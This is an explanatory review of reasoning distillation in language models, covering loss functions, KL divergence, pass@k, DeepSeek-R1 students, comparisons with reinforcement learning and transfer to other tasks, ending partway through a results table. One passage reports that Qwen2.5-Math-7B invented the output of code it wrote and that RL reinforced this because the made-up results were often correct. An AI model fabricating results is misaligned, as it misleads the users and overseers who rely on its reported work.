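# Reasoning distillation: how well reasoning learned from a stronger model transfers to a weaker one, and what limits it

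## What is reasoning distillation, and when does it count as reliable?

Reasoning distillation trains one language model, the student, on the written reasoning of another, the teacher. The aim is a small model that can solve many of the same problems as the teacher, which is usually larger and more expensive to run. How much of the teacher's ability the student gains varies widely between experiments, partly because researchers measure it in different ways.

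A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one, a digit or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. In training by next-token prediction, the model computes the same probabilities for existing text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable.

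A model that answers immediately has to do all its work before the first token of the answer. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it can use each step to compute the next. These written steps are called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (released in 2025), to write long traces before answering. Generating these traces takes a lot of compute, which *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) gives as the usual reason for distilling such models into smaller ones.

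Distillation is older than reasoning models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean built on work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They trained one speech-recognition network to reproduce the averaged predictions of ten, and it performed about as well as the ten together. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), Kim and Rush applied the idea to machine translation by training the student on the teacher's translations. Two groups distilled reasoning traces in December 2022. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun used GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (weights), to teach students as small as 0.3 billion. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues trained students from Google's T5 family on traces from GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. In *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*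 (2023), Li, Hessel and colleagues trained students as small as 125 million parameters. Prompting a model to think step by step had previously helped only very large models, so the finding that small ones could learn to write useful steps was new. The traces in this early work were a few sentences long. Distilling the long traces of models like R1 has since become the main approach, according to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026).

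### The procedure and its loss

The standard procedure starts from problems with known answers. The teacher writes a trace and an answer for each problem, and the experimenter discards every trace that ends in a wrong answer and fine-tunes the student on the rest. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the general method this way, and the method has hardly changed since 2022. Experimenters often also collect several traces per problem. When Ho and colleagues went from one trace to 64 on a set of arithmetic word problems, the accuracy of their 6.7-billion-parameter student rose from 33% to 53%.

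The filter checks only the final answer, so it can let through faulty reasoning. On a task about calendar dates, Ho and colleagues found reasoning errors in 27.6% of the teacher's traces that had reached the correct answer. Their follow-up tests suggested that such traces could still help the student. The filter also removes the problems that the teacher finds hardest. Magister and colleagues recovered some of these by including the correct answer in the teacher's prompt. This raised the share of PaLM's traces that ended correctly from 60% to 79% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the sample of traces they inspected, most of the improvement came from corrected steps, not from attaching the correct answer to the same faulty reasoning.

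Fine-tuning then adjusts the student's weights to reduce a single number, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,\,r,\,y)\,\in\, D} \log P_S(r, y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $r$ is the teacher's trace, $y$ is the teacher's answer, and $D$ is the collection of examples that passed the filter. $P_S(r, y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student, given the problem, would write exactly that trace and then that answer. The loss is called the negative log-likelihood. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the minus sign makes the loss zero or positive. It would reach zero only if the student were certain to reproduce every example.

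The student assigns a probability to each token of the teacher's text, given the problem and the teacher's earlier tokens. The probability of the whole text is the product of these probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Each token therefore adds its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, to the loss. Less probable tokens add more. For example, tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 add 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30.

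*HEAL* (2026), which proposes a refinement of the procedure, splits the same sum into two parts, one for the trace and one for the answer given the trace. With a trace of two thousand tokens and an answer of ten, nearly all the terms belong to the trace. The loss falls whenever the student's predictions come closer to the teacher's text, whether or not the steps are true, so only the filter checks correctness.

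### Learning from text and learning from probabilities

At each position, the teacher computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but the finished text contains only the chosen token. Hinton and colleagues argued that much of what a model has learned lies in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. A student trained on the full set of probabilities, called "soft targets", also gets this information. In one experiment, Hinton's team removed every image of the digit 3 from the student's training set. After they corrected a single setting that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

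Kim and Rush distinguished two ways to use a teacher for language tasks. In word-level distillation, the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the next word at each position. In sequence-level distillation, the target is the teacher's distribution over entire sentences. There are far too many possible sentences to sum over, so Kim and Rush replaced the distribution with one high-scoring translation per source sentence. For German to English, that translation accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average, but the student still learned well. Reasoning distillation makes the same substitution with traces that can run to thousands of tokens, so a single trace represents a far smaller share of what the teacher might have written.

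Distillation still usually relies on the teacher's text because often nothing else is available. In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) distinguish black-box distillation, which uses only the teacher's text, from white-box distillation, which can also use its probabilities or internal states. Companies that sell access to a closed model often withhold the probabilities. Even with an open teacher, as Kajitsuka and colleagues point out, models from different developers may divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be matched token by token.

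Where the probabilities are available, training needs a measure of how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. Write $p_j$ for the teacher's probability of token $j$ and $q_j$ for the student's:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_j q_j \log \frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

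Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the teacher's and student's distributions agree and positive otherwise. Forward KL weights each mismatch by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's.

Suppose the next token can only be A or B, and the teacher gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. The student is too limited to match these probabilities, and can only split the probability evenly or give A nearly all of it.

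| Student's probabilities for A and B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Minimising forward KL selects the even split, because the near-certain student almost rules out B, which the teacher produces one time in five, and that omission alone adds 0.60 to its forward KL. Minimising reverse KL selects the near-certain student. Neglecting B adds almost nothing to its reverse KL because it hardly ever writes B, whereas the even-split student is penalised for writing B far more often than the teacher would. Forward KL therefore spreads a limited student's probability over everything the teacher might do, while reverse KL concentrates it on what the teacher does most.

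Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, point out that forward and reverse KL divergence have the same optimum, a student identical to the teacher, so the choice between them matters only if the student cannot represent the teacher or starts far from it. They also treat ordinary fine-tuning on text as minimizing forward KL, with the teacher's distribution known only through samples, so this standard procedure shares forward KL's tendency to spread probability widely. They prove that a student trained this way to convergence is on average more uncertain about the next token than its teacher, by exactly the divergence that remains between them.

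That leftover uncertainty can harm a model that has to write long passages. Gu and colleagues argued that it leads small students to produce text the teacher would almost never write, and they proposed reverse KL as the remedy. Recent work on language models increasingly uses reverse KL, as *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes, often combined with on-policy training, in which the student learns from text it wrote itself. The benefit seems to depend on how limited the student is. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen3 students with reverse KL, each on a teacher one size larger. On a set of olympiad problems, the 0.6-billion-parameter student gained 4.3 points, the 1.7-billion student gained 2.6, the 4-billion student gained nothing, and the 8-billion student lost a point.

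### Four tests of reliable transfer

A benchmark score alone is weak evidence that a distilled student has learned to reason like its teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student that matches the teacher's score may still have lost abilities the benchmark didn't measure, such as checking its own work or handling rare cases. Transfer counts as reliable when the student scores higher than it did before distillation, closes a substantial share of the gap to the teacher, and keeps the gain on unfamiliar tasks, and when these results hold across different students and teachers.

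Distillation should raise a student's score above its pre-distillation baseline, the score before any training on the teacher's traces, but influential comparisons of teachers left this baseline out. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated one of them with the baseline added, using Qwen2.5 students from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and five mathematics benchmarks. In most configurations distillation had made the student worse, so the original comparison had mostly ranked teachers by how much they harmed the student. Training on full probabilities can also fail to improve on the baseline. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), every distilled student scored below the original Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The students of 2022 started from much lower scores, which left more room for improvement than for decline. Ho and colleagues' largest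 student solved 5% of a set of word problems before distillation and 33% after.

A rise in accuracy can also mean different things. Researchers examine it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct; pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Since $p$ is unknown, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, collect $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

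$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

where the fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. One of their programming models solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 77.5% within a hundred.

Accuracy and pass@k can move in opposite directions. A student that solves one problem half the time and another a tenth of the time has an accuracy of 30% and a pass@10 of about 83%. If training lifts the easier problem to 90% and drops the harder one to zero, accuracy rises to 45% while pass@10 falls to 50%. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of trade-off when they distilled only on questions the student could already sometimes solve, as accuracy improved on easier questions at the expense of the hardest ones. A model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 on a reported 800,000 responses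 improved on both measures, which Kim and colleagues attribute to new knowledge in the data. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that a 7-billion-parameter student of R1 had a pass@k well above the starting model's. For the small students in *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), distillation raised average single-attempt scores, but never above what the starting student had achieved on the same benchmark with many attempts. Much of that gain may have been greater consistency on problems the student could already sometimes solve.

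The share of the gap closed puts the student's gain in proportion to what the teacher had to offer:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{distilled student} - \text{original student}}{\text{teacher} - \text{original student}}$$

If the student scores 40% before distillation, the teacher 90% and the distilled student 60%, distillation has closed 20 points of a 50-point gap, or 40%. Hinton and colleagues reported results in this form for their speech model, which kept more than 80% of the improvement from combining ten networks. Early figures for reasoning were lower. Magister and colleagues' largest student went from 8.11% to 21.99% on GSM8K, closing about 28% of the gap to PaLM's 56.90%. The measure is sensitive to small score changes when teacher and student start close together. If they start at 90% and 88%, a one-point change in the distilled student's score changes the share of the gap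 closed by 50 percentage points.

Testing a student model on unfamiliar tasks shows whether it learned a method of reasoning or a habit that fits one kind of question. Magister and colleagues trained a student to track a coin through two flips, then tested it on longer sequences. With three flips, its accuracy was 86.7%, against 13.1% for a version trained on answers alone. With four, it was 70.5%, slightly below the answer-only version's 73.8%. On a second task, joining the last letters of words, both versions scored zero at every length beyond the one they had trained on. The three-flip result is hard to interpret because 13.1% on a yes-or-no question is far worse than guessing. The traces also came from a fixed template, which PaLM had reproduced almost perfectly, so the result is more about training on traces than about the teacher. Test questions can also be more familiar than they seem.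 Ho and colleagues noticed that many of their datasets used the same question templates in training and testing, so they had to split the data by template to confirm that their students kept meaningful ability.

A result should hold across several students and teachers, because a single pairing may work by chance. Testing several pairings is especially important because some studies report a capacity gap, in which a student learns less from a much stronger teacher than from a weaker one. On GSM8K, Magister and colleagues' student reached 21.99% with PaLM as teacher and 18.42% with GPT-3, the weaker of the two, and closed a little over a quarter of the gap to its teacher in both cases. On StrategyQA, which requires factual knowledge as well as reasoning, training on the teachers' traces lowered the student's score from 68.12% to 67.15% with PaLM and 63.77% with GPT-3. The paper's text reports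 a rise to 71.98%, but its results table lists that figure for a student trained on the reasoning steps supplied with the dataset, not on a teacher model's.

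## How much of a teacher's ability do students gain, and does it hold on new tasks?

In 2022, Magister and colleagues' best student closed about a quarter of the gap to its teacher on school mathematics. In January 2025, DeepSeek released students that closed most of the gap on far harder problems. It made them by fine-tuning four Qwen models and two Llama models on 804,745 examples (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). About half the examples were mathematics, a quarter were programming, and most of the rest were general tasks such as writing and translation. DeepSeek produced the reasoning traces by sampling an intermediate version of R1 several times on each problem, keeping the correct responses, and dropping those that mixed languages or were hard to read. The mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, far longer than the 2022 traces.

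The table shows percentage accuracy on AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American high-school maths competition), MATH-500 (a broader set of competition problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming contests). It includes OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without a long reasoning trace, for comparison.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
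|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
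| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

DeepSeek's comparison leaves out the students' scores before distillation, but this makes little difference to the estimate for the 32-billion-parameter student. Distillation closed 91% of its gap to R1 on AIME if the original model scored zero, and 86% if it scored 30%. The smallest student closed at most 36% of the gap. It still scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, but well below it in science and programming.

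DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn to reason without a teacher, using reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely. After more than 10,000 steps of RL, Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the student distilled from R1, and it also scored lower on the other three benchmarks. In early experiments with two smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, RL made the answers longer and more repetitive without a meaningful gain on AIME. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the more economical way to train a small model, but that going beyond existing teachers may still take larger models and more RL.

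Developers now often combine distillation with RL. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, list several training pipelines that run distillation and then RL, sometimes over several rounds. Starting models have also improved, so a good student needs less data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics traces from Qwen3-32B, a dataset about a fortieth the size of DeepSeek's. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 14.7% to 66.0%, not far below DeepSeek's student of the same size. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from 12.0% to 47.7%. Even very small models now do well on the easier benchmarks. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, distilled a 1-billion-parameter student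 from a 7-billion-parameter teacher, then applied fine-tuning and RL. The student scored 79.8% on GSM8K, compared with 22% for Magister and colleagues' best student.

### How much did the student already know?

If a few thousand examples are enough, fine-tuning may mostly bring out ability that the student already had. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. The model then scored 50% on AIME 2024, and 57% when the researchers made it think longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it tried to stop. LIMO (Ye and colleagues, 2025) used fewer than a thousand examples. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the s1 result as showing that reasoning ability is latent in the pretrained weights. A model of the same size scored 72.6% on the same test after fine-tuning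 on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, so the larger dataset may still have added something, although the teachers and the exact starting models differed.

An experiment by Ren and colleagues bears more directly on latent ability. They trained students on traces for Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. The traces show how to search, backtrack and check a result, but contain almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic. Qwen3-14B-Base still improved from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024 and from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA Diamond. Countdown can't have taught the model number theory or chemistry, so it must have already known enough of both but used that knowledge poorly. InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but started out weaker at mathematics, improved only from 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME.

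Repeated sampling gives similar evidence. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B-Base solved 16% of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt and 66% within 64 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 blind guesses would include the right answer only about 6% of the time. After fine-tuning on 40,000 traces from Qwen3-32B, the model solved 63% with one attempt, about as many as it had previously solved within 64.

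A small dataset may not improve a very weak student at all. Javaheri and colleagues generated new traces for the s1 questions and trained two Qwen2.5 students on them. The 7-billion-parameter student's average score on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 70.0% to 79.6%, almost the same as with their usual training set. The 0.5-billion-parameter student's GSM8K score fell from 35.6% to 35.0%, whereas the usual set raised it to 45.1%.

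Some distilled students go beyond what the starting model could reach. One is DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, which has a higher pass@k than its starting model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* attributes this gain to new reasoning patterns from the teacher, and argues that RL can't take a model beyond what it could already solve with enough attempts. Kim and colleagues instead credit new knowledge in DeepSeek's data, because their own student, trained only on questions it could already sometimes answer, did not gain in the same way. Their experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, because leaving out the questions the student could never answer may also have removed the reasoning patterns that only hard problems require.

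The supposed limit on RL looks weaker in newer work. Cheng and colleagues found that after RL on mathematics, Qwen3-14B-Base solved 65% of AIME 2025 problems within 64 attempts, up from 46%. On BoxNet, a planning task the model rarely solved before training, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. They also classified the solution strategies in the model's responses to 240 questions. After RL, it used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7% of its responses used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. Some of those strategies may have been rare before training rather than new.

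### Distillation against reinforcement learning

In September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues reported results that seem to contradict DeepSeek's. They trained each of eight base models with RL and, separately, with distillation on the same questions. The teacher was Qwen2.5-14B after RL training, except for the smallest student, which learned from an RL-trained model of 1.5 billion parameters. Each student trained once on one trace per question. The scores are average accuracy in per cent on three mathematics sets, GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva Math.

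| Student | Before training | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |

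RL gave higher accuracy for seven of the eight students. Distillation followed by RL did best wherever the researchers tried it, but they lacked the compute to try it on models above 3 billion parameters. Distilling first added between 0.5 and 1.3 points over RL alone for the Qwen students, and more than 6 points for Llama and Gemma.

The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often answered in Python code and made up the code's output. RL reinforced this behavior because the invented output was often correct, while distillation removed it because the teacher's traces contained no code. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compared distillation and RL on this same model, so its results could have been unrepresentative. However, its pass@k finding has held up elsewhere. Javaheri and colleagues drew 256 answers per question from versions of Llama-3.2-3B,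 Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2B. Distillation raised the chance of success within many attempts more than RL did, even though RL gave higher accuracy on the first attempt.

These results help to explain why distillation is a good preparation for RL. Both DeepSeek and Javaheri and colleagues used an RL algorithm called GRPO, which compares each attempt at a problem with the other attempts in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

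Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $G$ is the number of attempts, often 16. RL makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal their mean and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in a group of 16. If distillation raises its success rate to one in twenty, that chance rises to 56%.

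Javaheri and colleagues explain the difference between accuracy and pass@k through forward and reverse KL divergence. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text approximates forward KL. RL has no teacher, but they show that a common form of it is equivalent to minimising reverse KL to an imaginary perfect one. Let this teacher's probability of writing a response $x$ be $p^*(x) = e^{\alpha r(x)}/Z$, where $r(x)$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, $\alpha$ sets how strongly it favours correct responses, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Then

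$$\text{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p^*) = -\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{p_S}[r] - H(p_S) + \log Z$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{p_S}[r]$ is the student's average reward and $H(p_S)$ is the entropy of its responses, a measure of how varied they are. Since $Z$ is constant, minimising the divergence means maximising reward plus a bonus for variety, which is a standard RL objective. Reverse KL imposes little penalty for neglecting some of the correct solutions, so RL can concentrate on those the model already finds easily. Distillation pushes the student towards solutions it would rarely have produced, at the cost of giving some probability to wrong answers as well. Javaheri and colleagues call the application of this argument to pass@k speculative.

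Their experiments may also understate what distillation can do. They allowed only 2,048 tokens per answer, a third of the length of DeepSeek's average mathematics example. This limit may have cut off many answers when they replaced the usual teacher with Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, and the 7-billion-parameter student's average fell to 54.4%, below its score before training. They also trained on both right and wrong answers from the teacher, although keeping only correct traces added less than a point for the 0.5- and 7-billion students and made the 1.5-billion one much worse. They also compared two public models trained from Qwen2.5-32B. The one trained with RL averaged 93.6% and DeepSeek's student averaged 91.4%, but the benchmarks were so easy that both models were close to the maximum.

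Distillation does better against RL when answers are longer and problems are harder. Cheng and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens on AIME 2024, where Qwen3-14B-Base scored 63.0% after distillation and 33.1% after RL on mathematics. The gap was much smaller for Gemma-3-12B, at 31.4% against 28.4%, and RL gave it the higher score on MATH-500. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each method, using the same questions and number of updates. Distillation scored higher on all five reasoning benchmarks, though they did not equalise total compute. Long traces from a strong reasoning model therefore seem to help students of 12 to 32 billion parameters more than RL does on hard mathematics. RL has the advantage for small students with a modest teacher and short answers.

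### Outside the training domain

All the training in these comparisons included mathematics, and most of the tests were mathematical. Researchers have disagreed about whether the gains extend to other tasks since Chu and colleagues published *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* in 2025. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, means training on a fixed set of texts, and standard reasoning distillation is one form of it. Chu and colleagues compared SFT with RL on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task that used images. According to *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), models trained with SFT tended to memorise the training data and struggled when the test differed from it, while those trained with RL coped better. The models didn't train on long reasoning traces, as Ren and colleagues point out, so the result is weak evidence about distillation from a model like R1.

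Huan and colleagues (2025) found that SFT on mathematics transferred poorly to other domains. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also compared models trained only on mathematics. SFT improved a few non-reasoning skills and left others worse than before training, while RL had a more even effect.

Two 2026 studies trained the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics traces from the same teacher, Qwen3-32B, but got very different results outside mathematics. In the table, IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions and HaluEval measures truthfulness. The model's starting scores differ because the studies tested it differently.

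| Benchmark | Cheng and colleagues: before | After | Ren and colleagues: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 14.7 | 66.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 56.1 | 44.1 | 63.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 18.8 | 37.5 | 55.1 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 22.0 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 0.0 | 54.7 | 72.8 |

The length of training probably accounts for part of the difference. Cheng and colleagues evaluated their student after one and a half passes through the data, and Ren and colleagues after eight. During Ren and colleagues' training, scores outside mathematics often fell at first, then recovered and passed their starting level. The student's answers became very long early on, with many unproductive detours, and shortened as accuracy returned. Repetition seemed to matter more than variety. With the number of updates held fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9%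 on GPQA Diamond, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. But short training can't be the whole explanation, because even that single pass left the student at 59.8% on IFEval, far above the 22.0% in Cheng and colleagues' study.

Some of the collapse that Cheng and colleagues measured may reflect how the student answered more than what it knew. Its score of exactly zero on HaluEval suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. On HEAD-QA and MC-TACO, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers, so it didn't have to write anything. The distilled Qwen student did not decline on either test, and it rose from 50.0% to 66.7% on MC-TACO. Gemma-3-12B fell on both, by 5 and 9 points, so its losses don't seem to come only from the form of its answers.

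Cheng and colleagues offer a theory of why distillation should cause more forgetting than RL. They treat a response as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. In their simplified model, RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems and keeps the original model's preferences among them, while SFT strengthens only the strategies the teacher demonstrated. Performance on a new task that needs a different strategy will therefore drop more under SFT. RL can also cause forgetting, because strategies that fail on the training problems lose probability. After RL on mathematics, their Qwen model improved from 29.4% to 35.3% on LiveCodeBench but fell from 66.2% to 59.6% on IFEval.

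The best evidence that distilled reasoning can transfer comes from training on one subject and testing on another. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on programming traces alone, and it reached 60.3% on AIME 2024, only 6 points below the version trained on mathematics. Transfer also depended heavily on the quality of the examples and on the student's capability. Training on short human-written solutions to the same mathematics questions, some with missing steps, lowered the model's LiveCodeBench score from 37.5% to 20.4%. With the same mathematics traces and training schedule, students with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less than the 14-billion-parameter one, and a 1.7-billion-parameter student improved little or got worse on every benchmark.

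A student's training loss is a poor predictor of these outcomes. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compared students trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of R1, with students trained on traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The students trained on R1 traces had much lower training loss but scored worse on reasoning benchmarks. Removing the R1 traces that branched most often into new approaches improved the average score over five benchmarks by 3.6%.

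### Reasoning and factual recall

A student may gain reasoning skill from a teacher without gaining its factual knowledge. He et al. examined this in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and final fine-tuning that continues next-token prediction on a smaller, carefully chosen corpus. They took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 60 billion more. Ordinary training used only the actual next token as the target, while distillation added the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens. This differs from fine-tuning on reasoning traces because the text came from the corpus, not the teacher, and the researchers could see the teacher's probabilities.

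With a 7-billion-parameter teacher and equal weight on the two targets, the student scored 57.8% on GSM8K, compared with 40.4% after ordinary training. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, it scored 53.9%, compared with 56.7%. The researchers tried three sizes of teacher, both directions of KL divergence and several weightings, but no combination beat ordinary training on factual recall. In students that began from random weights, however, moderate distillation with forward KL improved both reasoning and recall.

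He and colleagues attribute the difference to which facts the student still has to learn. The teachers' probabilities were more concentrated for mathematics and instructions than for general web text. The student also learned facts earlier when the teacher predicted them confidently. By the end of pre-training, it had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth of questions where the teacher was most certain, and 5% in the fifth where the teacher was least certain. Most of the facts still missing when mid-training began were therefore ones the teacher was uncertain about, where its predictions could help least.

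The loss function shows how an uncertain teacher slows learning. Suppose the student gives the correct next token a probability $q$ and the teacher gives it $p$. When forward KL has weight $\alpha$ and the corpus has weight $1-\alpha$, the push towards the correct token is proportional to

$$(1-\alpha)(1-q) + \alpha(p-q)$$

Ordinary training has $\alpha = 0$, so the push is $1-q$. If neither model gives the correct token much probability, $p$ and $q$ are near zero, and the push with $\alpha = 0.5$ is about half as strong as in ordinary training. He et al. measured a reduction of about this size for the facts the teacher was least certain about.

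A remedy called Switch Distillation uses the teacher only for the fifth of tokens where its probabilities are most concentrated and trains on the corpus for the rest. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, the student averaged 44.7% on reasoning, compared with 26.1% after ordinary training, and lost only one point on factual recall. The recall gap disappeared after further fine-tuning and RL, while the reasoning advantage remained.

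DeepSeek's smallest student showed a similar imbalance. It beat GPT-4o on competition mathematics but scored 16 points below GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on specialist knowledge. The cause may be different here, since a model with 1.5 billion parameters can store only a limited number of facts, however it is trained.

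## Does a stronger teacher make a better student?

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* that developers often choose the strongest available model as the teacher, assuming that a better problem-solver also teaches better. Magister and colleagues' early results fitted that assumption, since their student learned more school mathematics from PaLM than from the weaker GPT-3. Other experiments have found a capacity gap, in which a student learns less from a stronger teacher. If capacity gaps are common, choosing a teacher takes a lot of compute, because a developer has to train a student on each candidate's traces to find out which works best.

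### Long traces and large teachers

Much of the dispute concerns an experiment by Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They fine-tuned ten students, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on solutions to the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. All ten were "instruct" versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama models, which their developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

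The trace-length comparison used two teachers of the same size. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, writes long traces that try alternatives and return to earlier steps, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct writes short, direct solutions. The teacher-size comparison used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which both write short solutions. Each comparison included only problems that both teachers had solved, 5,383 for trace length and 4,539 for teacher size, so that both sets of traces covered the same problems.

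Each student trained for two passes through the data and then took five mathematics tests: MATH, GSM8K, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (an easier competition than AIME) and OlympiadBench. The table gives the average score in per cent.

| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
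| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
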